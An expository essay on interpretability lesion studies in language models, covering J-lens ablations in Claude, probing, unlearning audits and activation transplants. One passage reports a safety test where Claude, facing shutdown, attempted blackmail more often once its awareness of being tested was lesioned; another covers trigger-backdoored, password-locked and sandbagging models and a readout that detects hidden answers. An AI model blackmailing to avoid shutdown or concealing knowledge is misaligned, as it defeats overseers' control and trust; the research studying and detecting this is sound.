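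The Broca-like and Wernicke-like lesions for the same model and task shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion. Across 13 such pairs, the overlap was about three times what would be expected by chance. On new prompts, only 1 of 184 scored answers matched the lesion's type. The lesioned models still did worse on 15 short comprehension and repetition questions, with a median of 4 correct, compared with 8.5 for the same models intact. So the search had found lesions that damaged language broadly and happened to make one answer look like a particular disorder.

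A champagne study could have the same problem. Someone who keeps silencing attention heads until the model fails on "Champagne comes from the country of" may find a set that only makes it fail on that wording. Choosing the lesion with some wordings and testing it on others guards against this.

None of this shows whether a lesioned model has kept a particular fact. The most suggestive case is the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 101 heads silenced. Asked for the story of Cinderella, it produced "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." Asked whether it knew the story, it produced "yes." This looks like knowledge without expression, but "yes" is an easy answer to produce and contains nothing about Cinderella. The researchers also tested the lesioned models on general facts and world history, where the probability of the right answer fell to a median of about 41% of its earlier value (a drop of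 0.89 in its natural logarithm). That could reflect lost facts or a reduced ability to answer questions.

Yang and colleagues came closer to testing individual items. They damaged LLaVA 1.6, a vision-language model, and compared its errors on 175 pictures with those of 88 people with aphasia. For six of the eight types of response, including correct answers, the model and the patients tended to produce that type on the same pictures. But a model that calls a cat a dog may have failed to identify the animal or failed to produce its name. To tell which, the researchers would have to ask the damaged model what sound the animal makes. Similarly, to find out what the damaged Llama model had kept, someone could ask it what Cinderella left behind at the ball, offer a slipper among several plausible objects, and compare its answer with the one it gives to the same question about a different story.

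## Worked case: removing the representations a model is ready to put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues took up the question that the aphasia studies left open, whether a model can keep a fact it can no longer state. Working with Anthropic's Claude models, they located the internal directions that make a model ready to say particular words, removed the strongest of these, and tested what the model could still do. (The "global workspace" of the title comes from a theory of human consciousness, and the lesion results don't depend on that theory.) The lesion did a great deal of harm to reasoning, even though it targets words and so looks like an ideal way to produce expression loss. Some details of the design also influence which tasks survive.

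### How the J-lens works

Suppose we add a small vector to a model's residual stream at one layer and one token position while it reads a text. Later layers carry the change forward and attention spreads it to later positions, so the vectors at the top of the network shift slightly. If the change is small enough, the shift is proportional to it. The Jacobian is the matrix of these proportions, and researchers can compute it by backpropagation, which is also used to train the network.

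The Jacobian for a single text mixes the model's general readiness to say a word with whatever the model is doing with that idea in that text. Gurnee and colleagues isolated the general readiness by averaging. For each layer ℓ, they computed

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ],

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the top of the network at position t′. E is the average over all starting positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each.

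A small example shows why averaging helps. Suppose that adding a little of direction A raises the later score of "France" by 3, 4 and 2 in three texts, while adding direction B changes it by 9, −4 and −2. B has the largest single effect, but A's average is 3 and B's is 1, so A is the better candidate for representing a general readiness to say "France".

To read a vector h from layer ℓ, the researcher multiplies it by J_ℓ and treats the result as if it had come from the last layer:

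lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)).

Here norm is the model's usual final rescaling, W_U is the fixed matrix that gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which gives a ranked list of words. At each layer ℓ, every token has a direction called its J-lens vector, which is its row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. The further h extends along the J-lens vector for "France", the higher "France" ranks. Because the average includes later positions, the list contains both candidates for the next word and words the model may say later.

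An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and applies W_U directly. It works well in late layers but often gives fragments of words in earlier ones. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output from each layer, so it is a poor guide to intermediate steps. On a two-step prompt with the answer "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively later layers, while the tuned lens gave "red" almost from the start. A lesion based on the tuned lens would tend to remove the answer instead of the steps leading to it.

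In Claude Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readouts were mostly noise in the first third of the layers, named relevant concepts between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth, and then switched to predicting the next token. The lens can also name only single-token concepts, so "photosynthesis" appeared as "phot". This also limits lesions made with J-lens vectors. Exchanging Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed a composer's nationality from Russian to German when the team used directions built for whole names, but not when they used the J-lens vectors for the names' first fragments. Researchers should therefore check that a bridge is a single token before removing it.

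Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors that are weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. Without these limits, some combination of J-lens vectors could produce almost any activation, because a model's vocabulary has more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions. An activation's J-space component is the J-space vector nearest to it, and the remainder is what is left after subtracting that component. The J-space component accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

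### Removing ten directions at a time

For the main lesion, the team found the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token position and projected them out of the residual stream across a range of layers. The removed directions therefore varied with the text. At "champagne", for example, they might include wine, French and celebration. The light, medium and heavy versions of the lesion covered different ranges of layers. As a control, the team also removed random directions over the medium range.

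Removing random directions is a weak control if it removes much less of the signal than the lesion does. In a separate experiment on how Claude describes its own experience, the team used a control disturbance as large as the lesion. The lesion made the descriptions flat and mechanical, while the matched disturbance left them close to normal. This makes it less likely that the effects of J-space lesions are due only to their size, although the comparison covers only descriptions of Claude's own experience.

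The intact model answered nearly all the two-hop questions correctly, and the heavy lesion reduced its score to almost zero. The lesion disturbed next-token predictions much less at most positions in ordinary text. The predictions it did change usually depended on something the intact model had inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. In those cases, the lesioned model stayed fluent but gave a more generic continuation.

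The lesion removes only part of the J-space. About 25 J-lens vectors are active above chance at a typical position in the middle layers, so removing the ten strongest leaves the weaker ones in place. A task the model can still do after the lesion may depend on those remaining vectors.

### What the output exemption protects

The team exempted the J-lens vectors of the ten most likely next tokens in a clean run (one without the lesion). This guards against the fake loss described in the previous section, where a lesion deletes the answer's own direction. For "Champagne comes from the country of", the exemption protects "France". For the Paris question, it protects "Paris" but probably not "France", so the lesion can remove the bridge without directly removing the answer.

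Related words are one gap in this protection. "French" or "Frankreich" may fall outside the top ten even when "France" is first. J-lens vectors for related words can overlap, so projecting out "French" may also remove part of the signal along "France". Projecting out several related words among the ten could remove much more.

The exemption also doesn't cover words the model plans to say later. Just before "United Kingdom", the clean run's top ten would include "United" but perhaps not "Kingdom". In another of the team's experiments, Claude completed a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night," with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of the second line. When the team replaced "fight" with "light" in the residual stream, the line ended with "morning light". "Fight" would be an unlikely first word for that line, so the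 exemption wouldn't protect it. A lesioned model that writes a poor sonnet may therefore have lost its planned rhymes, which is closer to a problem of expression than of knowledge.

The exemption protects some questions more than others, which complicates comparisons between tasks. At the position where the model answers, France is exempt in the direct champagne question but not in the Paris question, and this alone could make direct recall look more robust than two-hop reasoning. At the word "champagne", the next token is likely to be something like "comes", so France can be removed there in both questions. Multiple choice probably gets the most protection, because the letters A, B, C and D can all fit into the clean run's top ten.

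### Fourteen tasks under the same lesion

The team tested the lesioned model on fourteen tasks and compared its scores with those of intact Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model.

| Result | Tasks | What the model has to produce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost unchanged, even under the heavy lesion | MMLU exam questions, SQuAD reading comprehension, sentiment, grammatical acceptability, odd one out | A letter, a label, an item from a list or a phrase copied from a passage |
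| Well below intact Haiku 4.5 | TriviaQA, two-hop questions, analogies, translation, summaries, Caesar ciphers, sonnets | Mostly words that the prompt doesn't supply |
| Much more robust with written steps than without | GSM8K maths problems, in two versions | A number, with or without the working |

Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between shallow tasks, which the model can do without the J-space, and tasks that require it to infer something and build on that inference. The maths results fit this interpretation well, because a model that answers directly has to hold its intermediate values internally. In Claude Opus 4.5, the J-lens showed such values for the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The number 21 reached the top of the readout first, followed by 42 a little deeper in the network and then 49.

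The third column of the table suggests another interpretation. The model picks from options or copies from the prompt in every task that survived, but has to produce something new in nearly every task that collapsed. The surviving tasks therefore test recognition rather than recall, and their answers are also, roughly, the ones that the exemption protects well. The exemption may help explain the maths result too. When the model writes "21" as part of its working, "21" is a likely next token and is therefore exempt, but the lesion can remove it when the model answers directly.

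The battery doesn't tell us which interpretation is right, because it doesn't ask the same questions with and without options.

### Ordinary recall is not clearly spared

Performance collapsed on TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering any options, even though Gurnee and colleagues name one-step factual recall among the tasks that seem automatic and independent of the J-space. If direct recall had survived while two-hop reasoning failed, the experiment would show quite clearly that the model had lost the ability to combine facts.

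They also suggest that "automatic" could be defined as independent of the J-space. That would be a reasonable use of the word, but it would make the survival of automatic tasks true by definition rather than a finding, and TriviaQA would count as not automatic.

Comparing TriviaQA with MMLU doesn't establish that the lesioned model kept its facts but could no longer produce them, because the two tests cover different facts as well as using different formats. MMLU covers school and professional subjects, many of which appear often in training text, while TriviaQA contains quiz questions, some about obscure people and events. Quiz questions also tend to describe things indirectly. A model might need two steps to answer "Which drink takes its name from the region around Reims?", even though the question looks like direct recall. The drop in TriviaQA could therefore come from the format, from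 weaker knowledge or from hidden extra steps.

Another of the team's experiments gives stronger evidence that simple recall can depend on the J-space. It used swaps, which exchange one concept for another instead of removing it. Let V contain the J-lens vectors for France and China, and let c be the amounts of each in the activation h. The swap is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where σ exchanges the two amounts. An activation with 5 units of France and 1 of China ends up with 1 of France and 5 of China, and everything else stays the same.

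The team applied this swap to prompts that need only one fact, such as "the capital of France is". Claude then gave the capital of China, and the same swap also changed its answers about language and continent to China's. Across four countries and four kinds of question, 42 of 48 swaps made the new country's answer the most likely one. Swaps worked less well for months, rarely for animals, and never for number words at normal strength. Overall, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded.

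So when Claude recalls a fact about a country, it can take the country from the J-space, even in a single step. This doesn't prove that recall needs the J-space. Inserting China gives Claude a wrong cue, but if France were only removed, Claude might still use the word "France" in the prompt. The failures with numbers are ambiguous too. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words.

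### When the report changes but routine use does not

Other swaps changed what the model said about a piece of information much more than how it used that information in routine processing. In one example, the team gave Claude a short Spanish passage and swapped the model's internal representation of Spanish for that of French. Claude then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. Across eight passages, reports and inferences followed the swap on almost every trial, while continuation and detection hardly changed.

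The model seems to use information it can't report correctly, but this differs from expression loss as defined for the champagne example, because the swap also changed the answers to questions about authors, greetings and currencies. Those questions need the language as an unstated step, so they correspond to the Paris question. Routine use survived, so a researcher who tests only direct and two-hop questions could miss information that the model still has.

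This result is limited because the team made the swap only at the tokens of the question, so a model continuing the passage could still use the Spanish words above it. A second experiment avoided this by making the swap at every position. Claude read passages with lines of a fixed width and either continued them, gave the number of characters in a line, or gave the first letter of that number. In one case the correct count was 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the reported count to 65 and the first letter from F to S, but the model still broke its lines in the same place.

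When the model continued the passage, the J-lens showed no line counts, so the swap had little to exchange. The model must have held the width in some other form, since it wrapped the text correctly. When it was asked to report the number, number tokens appeared in the J-lens at twenty positions in the same passage. Grammar showed a similar pattern. Claude continued a passage in the past tense without "past" appearing in the J-lens, and the word appeared only when Claude was asked about time. So if "France" disappears from the J-lens after a lesion, the model may still hold the fact in a form the lens can't show.

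### Swapping the bridge

The team also swapped the bridge, the unstated intermediate answer, in two-hop questions. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing spider with ant inside the model changed its answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal appears in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 such questions, the model gave the correct answer for the new bridge in 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

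These figures don't show whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. To test that, the team built a direction for each bridge without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same bridge in different ways and subtracting the average for all bridges. They split each direction into its J-space component, typically 10 to 15% of the variance, and the remainder, then swapped each part separately on 90 questions. They had run a similar test on plain reporting, where the model thinks of an item such as a sport and then names it.

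| What the team swapped | Reporting: new item in the top five | Two-hop: new answer ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the separate direction | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space signals held at their normal values | 0% | 6% |

The last row helps explain the 28%. Changing the remainder can cause later layers to write the new bridge back into the J-space. Holding the relevant signals at their clean-run values prevented this and removed most of the effect. The remainder contains most of the information about the bridge, but the model's answer depends mainly on the small part in the J-space.

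The columns use different measures, so the percentages can't be compared across columns. Within each column, however, the J-space component accounts for most of the effect. This is good evidence for the shared representation that can make a lost ability to express knowledge look like a loss of the knowledge itself.

### Naming a country and avoiding it

One experiment came closer to separating the two uses. It used sentences that implied something without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. In one task Claude had to name the country described, and in the other it had to name a different country. Both tasks require Claude to identify France, but only the first requires it to answer "France".

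On 63 items the intact model handled well, the team removed the implied concept's J-lens vector, either early in the middle layers (38 to 54% of the model's depth) or late (75 to 92%). Early removal left naming almost unchanged but made the model about five times as likely to name the country it was supposed to avoid. Removing a similar concept instead, with a disturbance of equal size, had a much smaller effect. Late removal made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks.

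After early removal, the model could therefore still say "France", but one use of the concept was impaired. Late removal damaged its ability to say the word. The avoidance task can't show whether the model could still use the concept after late removal, because a model that can't say "France" avoids it automatically. A better test would be to ask the model which currency the tourists needed, or which city the tower stands in. If it answered correctly after late removal but couldn't name the country, it would still be using France as an intermediate step.

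### Nanda's review and replication

Anthropic published outside reviews of the work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One reviewer, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives useful, imperfect access to it. He expects the J-lens's errors to matter more in lesions than in readouts, because removing a J-lens vector removes only part of a concept.

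Nanda uses the champagne question to explain an alternative to two-step reasoning. The model might combine a general "Frenchness" with a direction for capital cities and arrive at "Paris" without using France as a step. A lesion aimed at France would still remove some of the Frenchness and make "Paris" less likely, so it would seem to have interrupted two-step reasoning even though the model hadn't used any.

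The timing of the swaps in Claude counts against this. Swapping the bridge took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer. If both swaps worked by changing a shared Frenchness, they should take effect at about the same depth. Nanda finds this argument fairly persuasive.

Nanda's own replication, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, gave a different result for this test. They built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, from 25 texts instead of 1,000. They reproduced some of the main findings, including the results on multilingual prompts and a weak effect of swaps on what the model reported. In the two-hop questions, swapping the bridge had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris, whose directions may be closely related. The poetry and arithmetic tests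 failed, and he thinks mistakes in the replication or a weaker model could be the reason.

The replication weakens the assumption that a J-lens lesion in an open model will isolate the bridge. Anyone running the champagne test on Qwen should swap both France and Paris at several depths before interpreting a lesion. Nanda's listed experiments do not include the fourteen-task battery, so they provide no independent check of which abilities survive.

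Nanda's other objection concerns experiments in which the model writes at length. In one safety test, Claude had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. When the team removed J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the share of runs in which Claude wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Nanda points out that the lesion may partly have stopped the model from writing those words, and that an answer without "this is a test" may continue differently. He still expects part of the effect to be real, because the unlesioned model never attempted blackmail, even in runs where it didn't mention a test.

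This objection applies to some of the fourteen tasks, though Nanda did not direct it at them. A summary, a translation or a worked solution depends on the words the model has already written. A useful control would ban the same words from the output while leaving the internal activations alone. In the champagne test, the control would prevent the model from saying "France" and then ask for the capital. If the model still answers "Paris" under the ban but not after the lesion, the lesion has done more than stop it from saying "France".

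### What the lesion can tell us about each loss

Every lesion and swap in the study left the weights intact, so even the sharp fall on TriviaQA is no evidence that the model permanently lost stored knowledge. The MMLU scores show that a good deal of knowledge was still available during the lesion.

A different lesion in the same study gives a clearer example of access loss. The researchers added a concept such as lightning to the model's activations while it read the user's message, then asked whether it noticed an implanted thought. When they silenced the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that were best at carrying J-space content between positions, the rate at which Claude reported the concept fell from 54% to 9%. Silencing random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. Because the researchers had implanted the concept, they knew it was present at the earlier position. The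 lesion stopped it from reaching the answer, but changed the most likely next token in ordinary text at only 5% of positions. The same design could test whether the representation of France at "champagne" reaches the end of the prompt, although an implanted thought is not a stored fact.

Composition loss is a plausible explanation for the collapse in two-hop questions, especially since the swaps show that the bridge affects the answer. But the collapse alone doesn't establish it. If the heavy lesion cut recall of each separate fact to 30%, the product baseline would predict a two-hop score of at most 9%, even without any special damage to composition. Gurnee and colleagues could settle this by testing the separate facts from their 50 questions under the same lesion.

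General damage can't easily explain why five tasks hardly changed while others collapsed, although the exemption's protection and the easier answer formats could account for some of the gap. The comparison with Haiku shows that the losses were large, but not whether they were general, because a lesion could bring a model below Haiku's level by damaging one ability or many.

None of these experiments produced a model that couldn't say "France" but could still use the concept to reach "Paris". Removing France's J-lens vector only in the late layers might produce one, since the swaps suggest that the model uses the intermediate step before it settles on the answer. That result would show that a model can still use an intermediate step it can't put into words, but not whether other lesions ever have this effect.

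## Reading the fact inside the lesioned model

A lesioned model that answers neither "France" nor "Paris" may still represent France somewhere in its activations. A researcher can look for this representation without asking the model to say anything, by training a probe, applying the logit lens, or copying an activation into another run and observing its effect. These methods can miss a representation that is present or find one that the model doesn't use.

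### Training a probe without teaching it the fact

To build a linear probe for the champagne fact, the researcher runs the model on prompts about many products, records the residual stream h at a chosen layer and token position, and labels each vector with the product's country of origin. Training then finds a vector w_c and a constant b_c for every country c, so that the score

s_c = w_c·h + b_c

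is highest for the right country.

If champagne is among the training products, the probe can succeed even though the model has lost the fact. The lesioned model still receives the word "champagne" as input, so its activations still identify the drink, and the probe itself can learn to output "France" whenever it detects champagne. To prevent this, the researcher trains the probe on other products and tests it on champagne. The probe can then output "France" only if the model's activations for champagne share something with those for other French products.

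This problem affects some of the evidence on unlearning. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a decoder at each layer to write out answers from the hidden states of unlearned models, and concluded that unlearning mostly suppresses knowledge at the output instead of erasing it. But the decoders learned from answers in the forget set, the material the models were supposed to have lost. A decoder that can write free text can also memorise some answers or learn what a typical answer looks like. The conclusion would be better supported if the same decoders failed on a model that had never learned the facts.

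A probe can get held-out facts right by using clues in the words themselves. It may learn that names with French spelling go with France, which would give the right answer for champagne. The researcher can test for this with a made-up wine name, or by training the same probe on the token vectors before the first layer, where no facts have been retrieved yet. Only accuracy above these baselines is evidence that the model contains the fact.

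Another check measures how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), gave each word a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. They reasoned that a probe could learn such labels only by memorising them, and they defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels.

Suppose a probe identifies the right country in 85% of new sentences about drinks it was trained on. If it scores 80% when trained on false pairings, such as champagne with Japan and sake with Chile, its selectivity (the difference between the two scores) is only 5 points, and the 85% is weak evidence about what the model knows. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy, which is a good reason to keep probes simple.

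High control accuracy is a reason to doubt a probe's result, but it doesn't prove the result wrong. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the ideal way to solve a control task is pure memorisation, so the task doesn't resemble the one it is meant to check. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported a probe that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. It would have been the worst probe in the comparison if judged by this gap, called selectivity, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. A probe can learn any label assigned to a word, even a random one, because the activations identify the word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, still presents selectivity as the check on whether a high score reflects the model.

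For a single lost fact, the held-out test matters more than the control labels. No probe can predict a random label for a drink missing from its training data, so control accuracy on held-out drinks falls to chance however powerful the probe is. Control labels are useful earlier, for choosing a probe too simple to memorise much.

### A probe trained before the lesion

The researcher can also train the probe on the intact model, freeze it, and apply it to the lesioned one. The training data still has to exclude champagne. If the frozen probe reads "France" for champagne, the information has survived in its old place and format.

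A probe's failure is harder to interpret, because a lesion can shift activations that have nothing to do with the fact. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) trained classifiers to tell unlearned models from their originals. For models unlearned with RMU, which disturbs internal representations, classifiers that used activations succeeded even on prompts unrelated to the unlearned material. Such a shift could move every activation vector towards the region the probe classifies as Italy.

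The remedy is to test the frozen probe on other facts in the lesioned model. If it still reads Japan for sake and Mexico for tequila but fails on champagne, the probe works and the loss is specific. If it fails on everything, the researcher can train a new probe on the lesioned model's activations, again leaving champagne out of the training data. If only the retrained probe gets champagne right, that suggests the lesion changed how the information is encoded without removing it.

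The same fingerprint can also make a probe seem to work when it doesn't. If a researcher trains a probe to tell known facts from unknown ones, taking the known examples from the intact model and the unknown ones from the lesioned model, the probe could score perfectly just by detecting the lesion.

### A lie-detector test for hidden answers

Forensic examiners sometimes show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys, and look for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted this procedure to models that give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The method reads the residual stream at the last token of each option. From questions that the model answers correctly under normal conditions, it computes

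w = average of (x_correct − mean of x_wrong),

where x_correct is the vector at the correct option and the x_wrong are the vectors at the others. On a new question, option j scores

r_j = x_j·w,

and the option with the highest score is the one the model "recognises". For champagne, the researcher would compare the vectors at "Italy", "France", "Spain" and "Portugal". Anything the four vectors have in common adds the same amount to every score and can't change the ranking.

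The direction w represents whether an option is correct, regardless of subject, so the training questions don't need to mention champagne. Ten known questions were enough for 82% accuracy. But the prompt contains the answer, so this method uses the model's internal activations to test recognition, and the model may pass by starting from France and linking it to champagne.

Dingeto first told eight models to answer contrary to what they knew. The readout picked the correct option 70 to 87% of the time, compared with 28 to 40% on questions the models couldn't normally answer and 25% by chance. The table covers models that had undergone further training, and its "unknown" column gives the score on questions the model did not know.

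| Model | Treatment | Recognition before (%) | Recognition after (%) | Unknown (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | Trained to answer wrongly unless the prompt contains a trigger | – | 85 | 30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Locked behind a password | – | 93 | about 30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Circuit breaking, a safety method that derails harmful answers | – | 90 | about 30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Unlearning with RMU | 85 | 39 | 35 |
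| Qwen 2.5 7B | Unlearning with RMU | 85 | 36 | 35 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Unlearning with negative preference optimisation | 85 | 38 | 35 |

Dingeto concludes that the readout separates a model that hides an answer from one that has lost it. The results for hidden answers are strong and include two models that other researchers built. For a lesion study, these results show that a recognition signal can survive when the output is wrong, but they don't show expression loss, because the models could still state the answer when given the right prompt or password.

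The results for unlearning are more ambiguous. RMU scrambles activations on the target topic, so the readout would fail whether or not the weights still held the facts. Light retraining can recover some of them, so a failed readout doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone from the weights. When Dingeto unlearned only cybersecurity, recognition also fell in biology, from 91% to 68%, and in chemistry, from 76% to 51%.

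The readout also can't distinguish an erased fact from one the model never knew. This matters less in a lesion study, where the researcher can test the intact model first.

Dingeto's checks also show that a probe can easily miss knowledge that is present. In Gemma 2, recognition peaked at 85% at layer 24 of 43 but was near the baseline in both early and late layers. Reading the first token of each option instead of the last lowered recognition to 53%. In Gemma 3, a few dimensions with very large values dominated the others, and recognition was only 39% until Dingeto rescaled each dimension, which raised it to 74%. A negative result therefore requires a search over layers and positions, as well as a positive control, which is a known fact that the same probe can still read in the same lesioned model.

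### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can read information that plays no part in producing the answer. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) trained a linear probe to distinguish a text a model had memorised from an unmemorised paraphrase of the same length and style. When the researchers projected out the direction the probe was reading, the probe's signal collapsed, but the model could still recite the text.

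A researcher with a probe for France should run the same test on the intact model, because it still gives an answer that the test could change. If the model still answers "France" after the researcher removes the probe's direction, the probe may be reading a copy that later layers don't use, or a backup may have taken over. Adding the direction for Japan and checking whether the answer moves towards "Japan" helps distinguish these two explanations.

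In Dingeto's addition test, adding the recognition direction at the tokens of a wrong option made Gemma 2 choose that option in 18.9% of cases, compared with 0.5% for random directions of matched size. Adding the output direction for the option's letter had no effect, so the recognition direction was not simply pushing the model toward a letter. The model can evidently use this signal, but the modest success rate leaves room for other influences, and removing the direction did not establish that the model depends on it.

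Some evidence suggests that internal readings reflect usable knowledge on average. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) measured how much knowledge remained in the representations of unlearned models with up to 7 billion parameters. Attacks to extract the forgotten material succeeded more often on models where more knowledge remained. But this correlation is across models and methods, so it can't establish whether a model can still use a particular fact.

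Researchers nevertheless now use probing to help judge erasure. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) check for traces of an erased concept by measuring probe accuracy at each layer and asking multiple-choice questions. Checking every layer helps avoid missing a trace by looking in the wrong place, but a causal test is still necessary to show that the model can use any trace the probe finds.

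### The logit lens after an edit

The logit lens needs no training, so it can't learn the fact by accident. It measures the probability the model would give an answer if it stopped at an intermediate layer. A high value for "France" in the lesioned model is evidence that the word is already available at that layer, provided "France" scores much lower when the prompt is about sake. A low value proves little in early and middle layers, because the model may hold the fact in a form that later layers have yet to convert into a word.

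Information can affect the output even when a word-based lens doesn't show it. In forum comments about the J-lens, Pranav Viswanath reports splitting concept vectors into the parts inside and outside J-space, then injecting each part into Llama 70B. The model never named the concept when it received only the outside part, yet that part raised the log probability of the concept's word by 21, a more than billionfold increase in probability. Another Anthropic tool, which describes activations in words, identified the concept nearly every time. These are one person's results with artificial injections, and nobody seems to have repeated them on facts that a model retrieves by itself.

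Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, used the logit lens to check whether edits at different depths had removed knowledge or only suppressed it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, on chemistry, history and law questions in seven languages. They then used RMU to unlearn the chemistry, changing a single layer each time and training only on English, Spanish and Portuguese. The table gives percentages, with German as an example of a language left out of the unlearning.

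| Layer edited | English chemistry, answers correct | English chemistry, lens reading | German history and law, answers correct | German history and law, lens reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, before the extra training | 12 | 23.0 | 2 | 22.1 |
| None, after the extra training | 86 | 29.4 | 58 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 12.8 |
| 9 | 2 | 1.5 | 49 | 30.6 |
| 16 | 0 | 2.4 | 56 | 30.6 |
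| 30 | 86 | 29.4 | 58 | 30.7 |

Editing layer 2 removed the chemistry but also severely disrupted German history and law, which looks like general damage to how the model processes German. Editing layer 9 or 16 nearly eliminated the chemistry readings and barely changed the other subjects. Editing layer 30 did not change the readings. Li and colleagues conclude that the middle-layer edits removed the knowledge from the model's internal representations, but the late edit left it there.

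The figures fit another interpretation at least as well, which is that the edit stopped the model from giving any normal answer to a chemistry question, whether or not it removed the facts. A model that had only forgotten its chemistry should still guess right on about a quarter of four-option questions, but the edited models scored 0 to 2%. The lens reading was also unusually low after the edit. Before the extra training it was 23%, about what a model would give by spreading its probability over four letters. After the edit at layer 9 it was 1.5%, far below the level of a model that had never learned the material.

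The comparison between layers is also less informative than it looks. After the edit at layer 30, the model still answered 86% of the English chemistry questions, so its answers alone showed that the knowledge was still there. Scrambling the residual stream at any depth should disrupt the answers, so the unchanged scores suggest that training barely changed layer 30. Li and colleagues tried other training settings and got the same failure. The chemistry results contain no example of the hard case for a lens, a model that still holds the fact but can't answer.

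The result also depends on which layer the researcher reads. Li and colleagues name layers 9 and 32 as their checkpoints but give only one reading for each edit, without saying which layer it came from. An edit at layer 30 can't affect a reading at layer 9, because computation runs from lower layers to higher ones. At layer 32, the lens reading is nearly the same as the model's output. For the champagne fact, it would be better to report readings at every layer, and to give the lead of "France" over "Italy" instead of a raw probability.

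### Transplanting an activation

A transplant uses the model's own later layers to read an activation. The researcher records the activation in one run, the donor, and substitutes it for the corresponding activation in another run, the recipient. The J-space swaps in Claude were similar, but exchanged chosen directions instead of a whole activation.

Suppose the donor is the lesioned model on a prompt about champagne, and the recipient is the intact model on "The capital of the country sake comes from is". If copying the vector from "champagne" to "sake" changes the answer from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the lesioned model's activation contained enough information for the intact model to produce "Paris", but it may not have encoded France itself. The intact model could have identified champagne from the transplanted vector and looked up the country in its own undamaged weights. To rule this out,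 the researcher can transplant the vector at a layer after the lookup and disable the later MLP blocks at that position.

A failed transplant is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information may sit at another token or the researcher may have inserted it too late for the next step to use. Researchers should interpret the failure only if the same transplant from an unlesioned donor succeeds.

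A successful transplant doesn't show whether the vector carried "France", which the recipient then used to find the capital, or "Paris" itself. The distinction matters for composition loss because a model that only passes on a finished answer hasn't combined anything at that point.

He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, designed a transplant that distinguishes these possibilities. They built a small language model, AFGW, from modules that can exchange information only through a shared channel. One module reads sentences about who holds each object, and another reads sentences about where each person is. The model needs information from both modules to answer "Where is the football?"

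The model answers correctly, and it fails when the researchers cut the channel, but two different mechanisms could explain both results. The first module may send the holder's name, and the location module may look that person up in its own records, which He and Wu call recombination. Or the message may already contain the place, and the location module only relays it. An ordinary transplant doesn't distinguish the two if recombination would also produce the donor's answer.

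He and Wu therefore chose pairs of inputs for which each account predicts a different place. In the recipient input, Jeff has the football in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In the donor input, Bill has the football in the kitchen. The researchers replace only the first module's message in the recipient run with its message from the donor run. If the message has no effect, the model should still answer "room". "Kitchen" would mean that the message carries the donor's answer. If the message identifies Bill and the location module looks him up in the recipient's records, the answer should be "hospital", which is correct for neither input.

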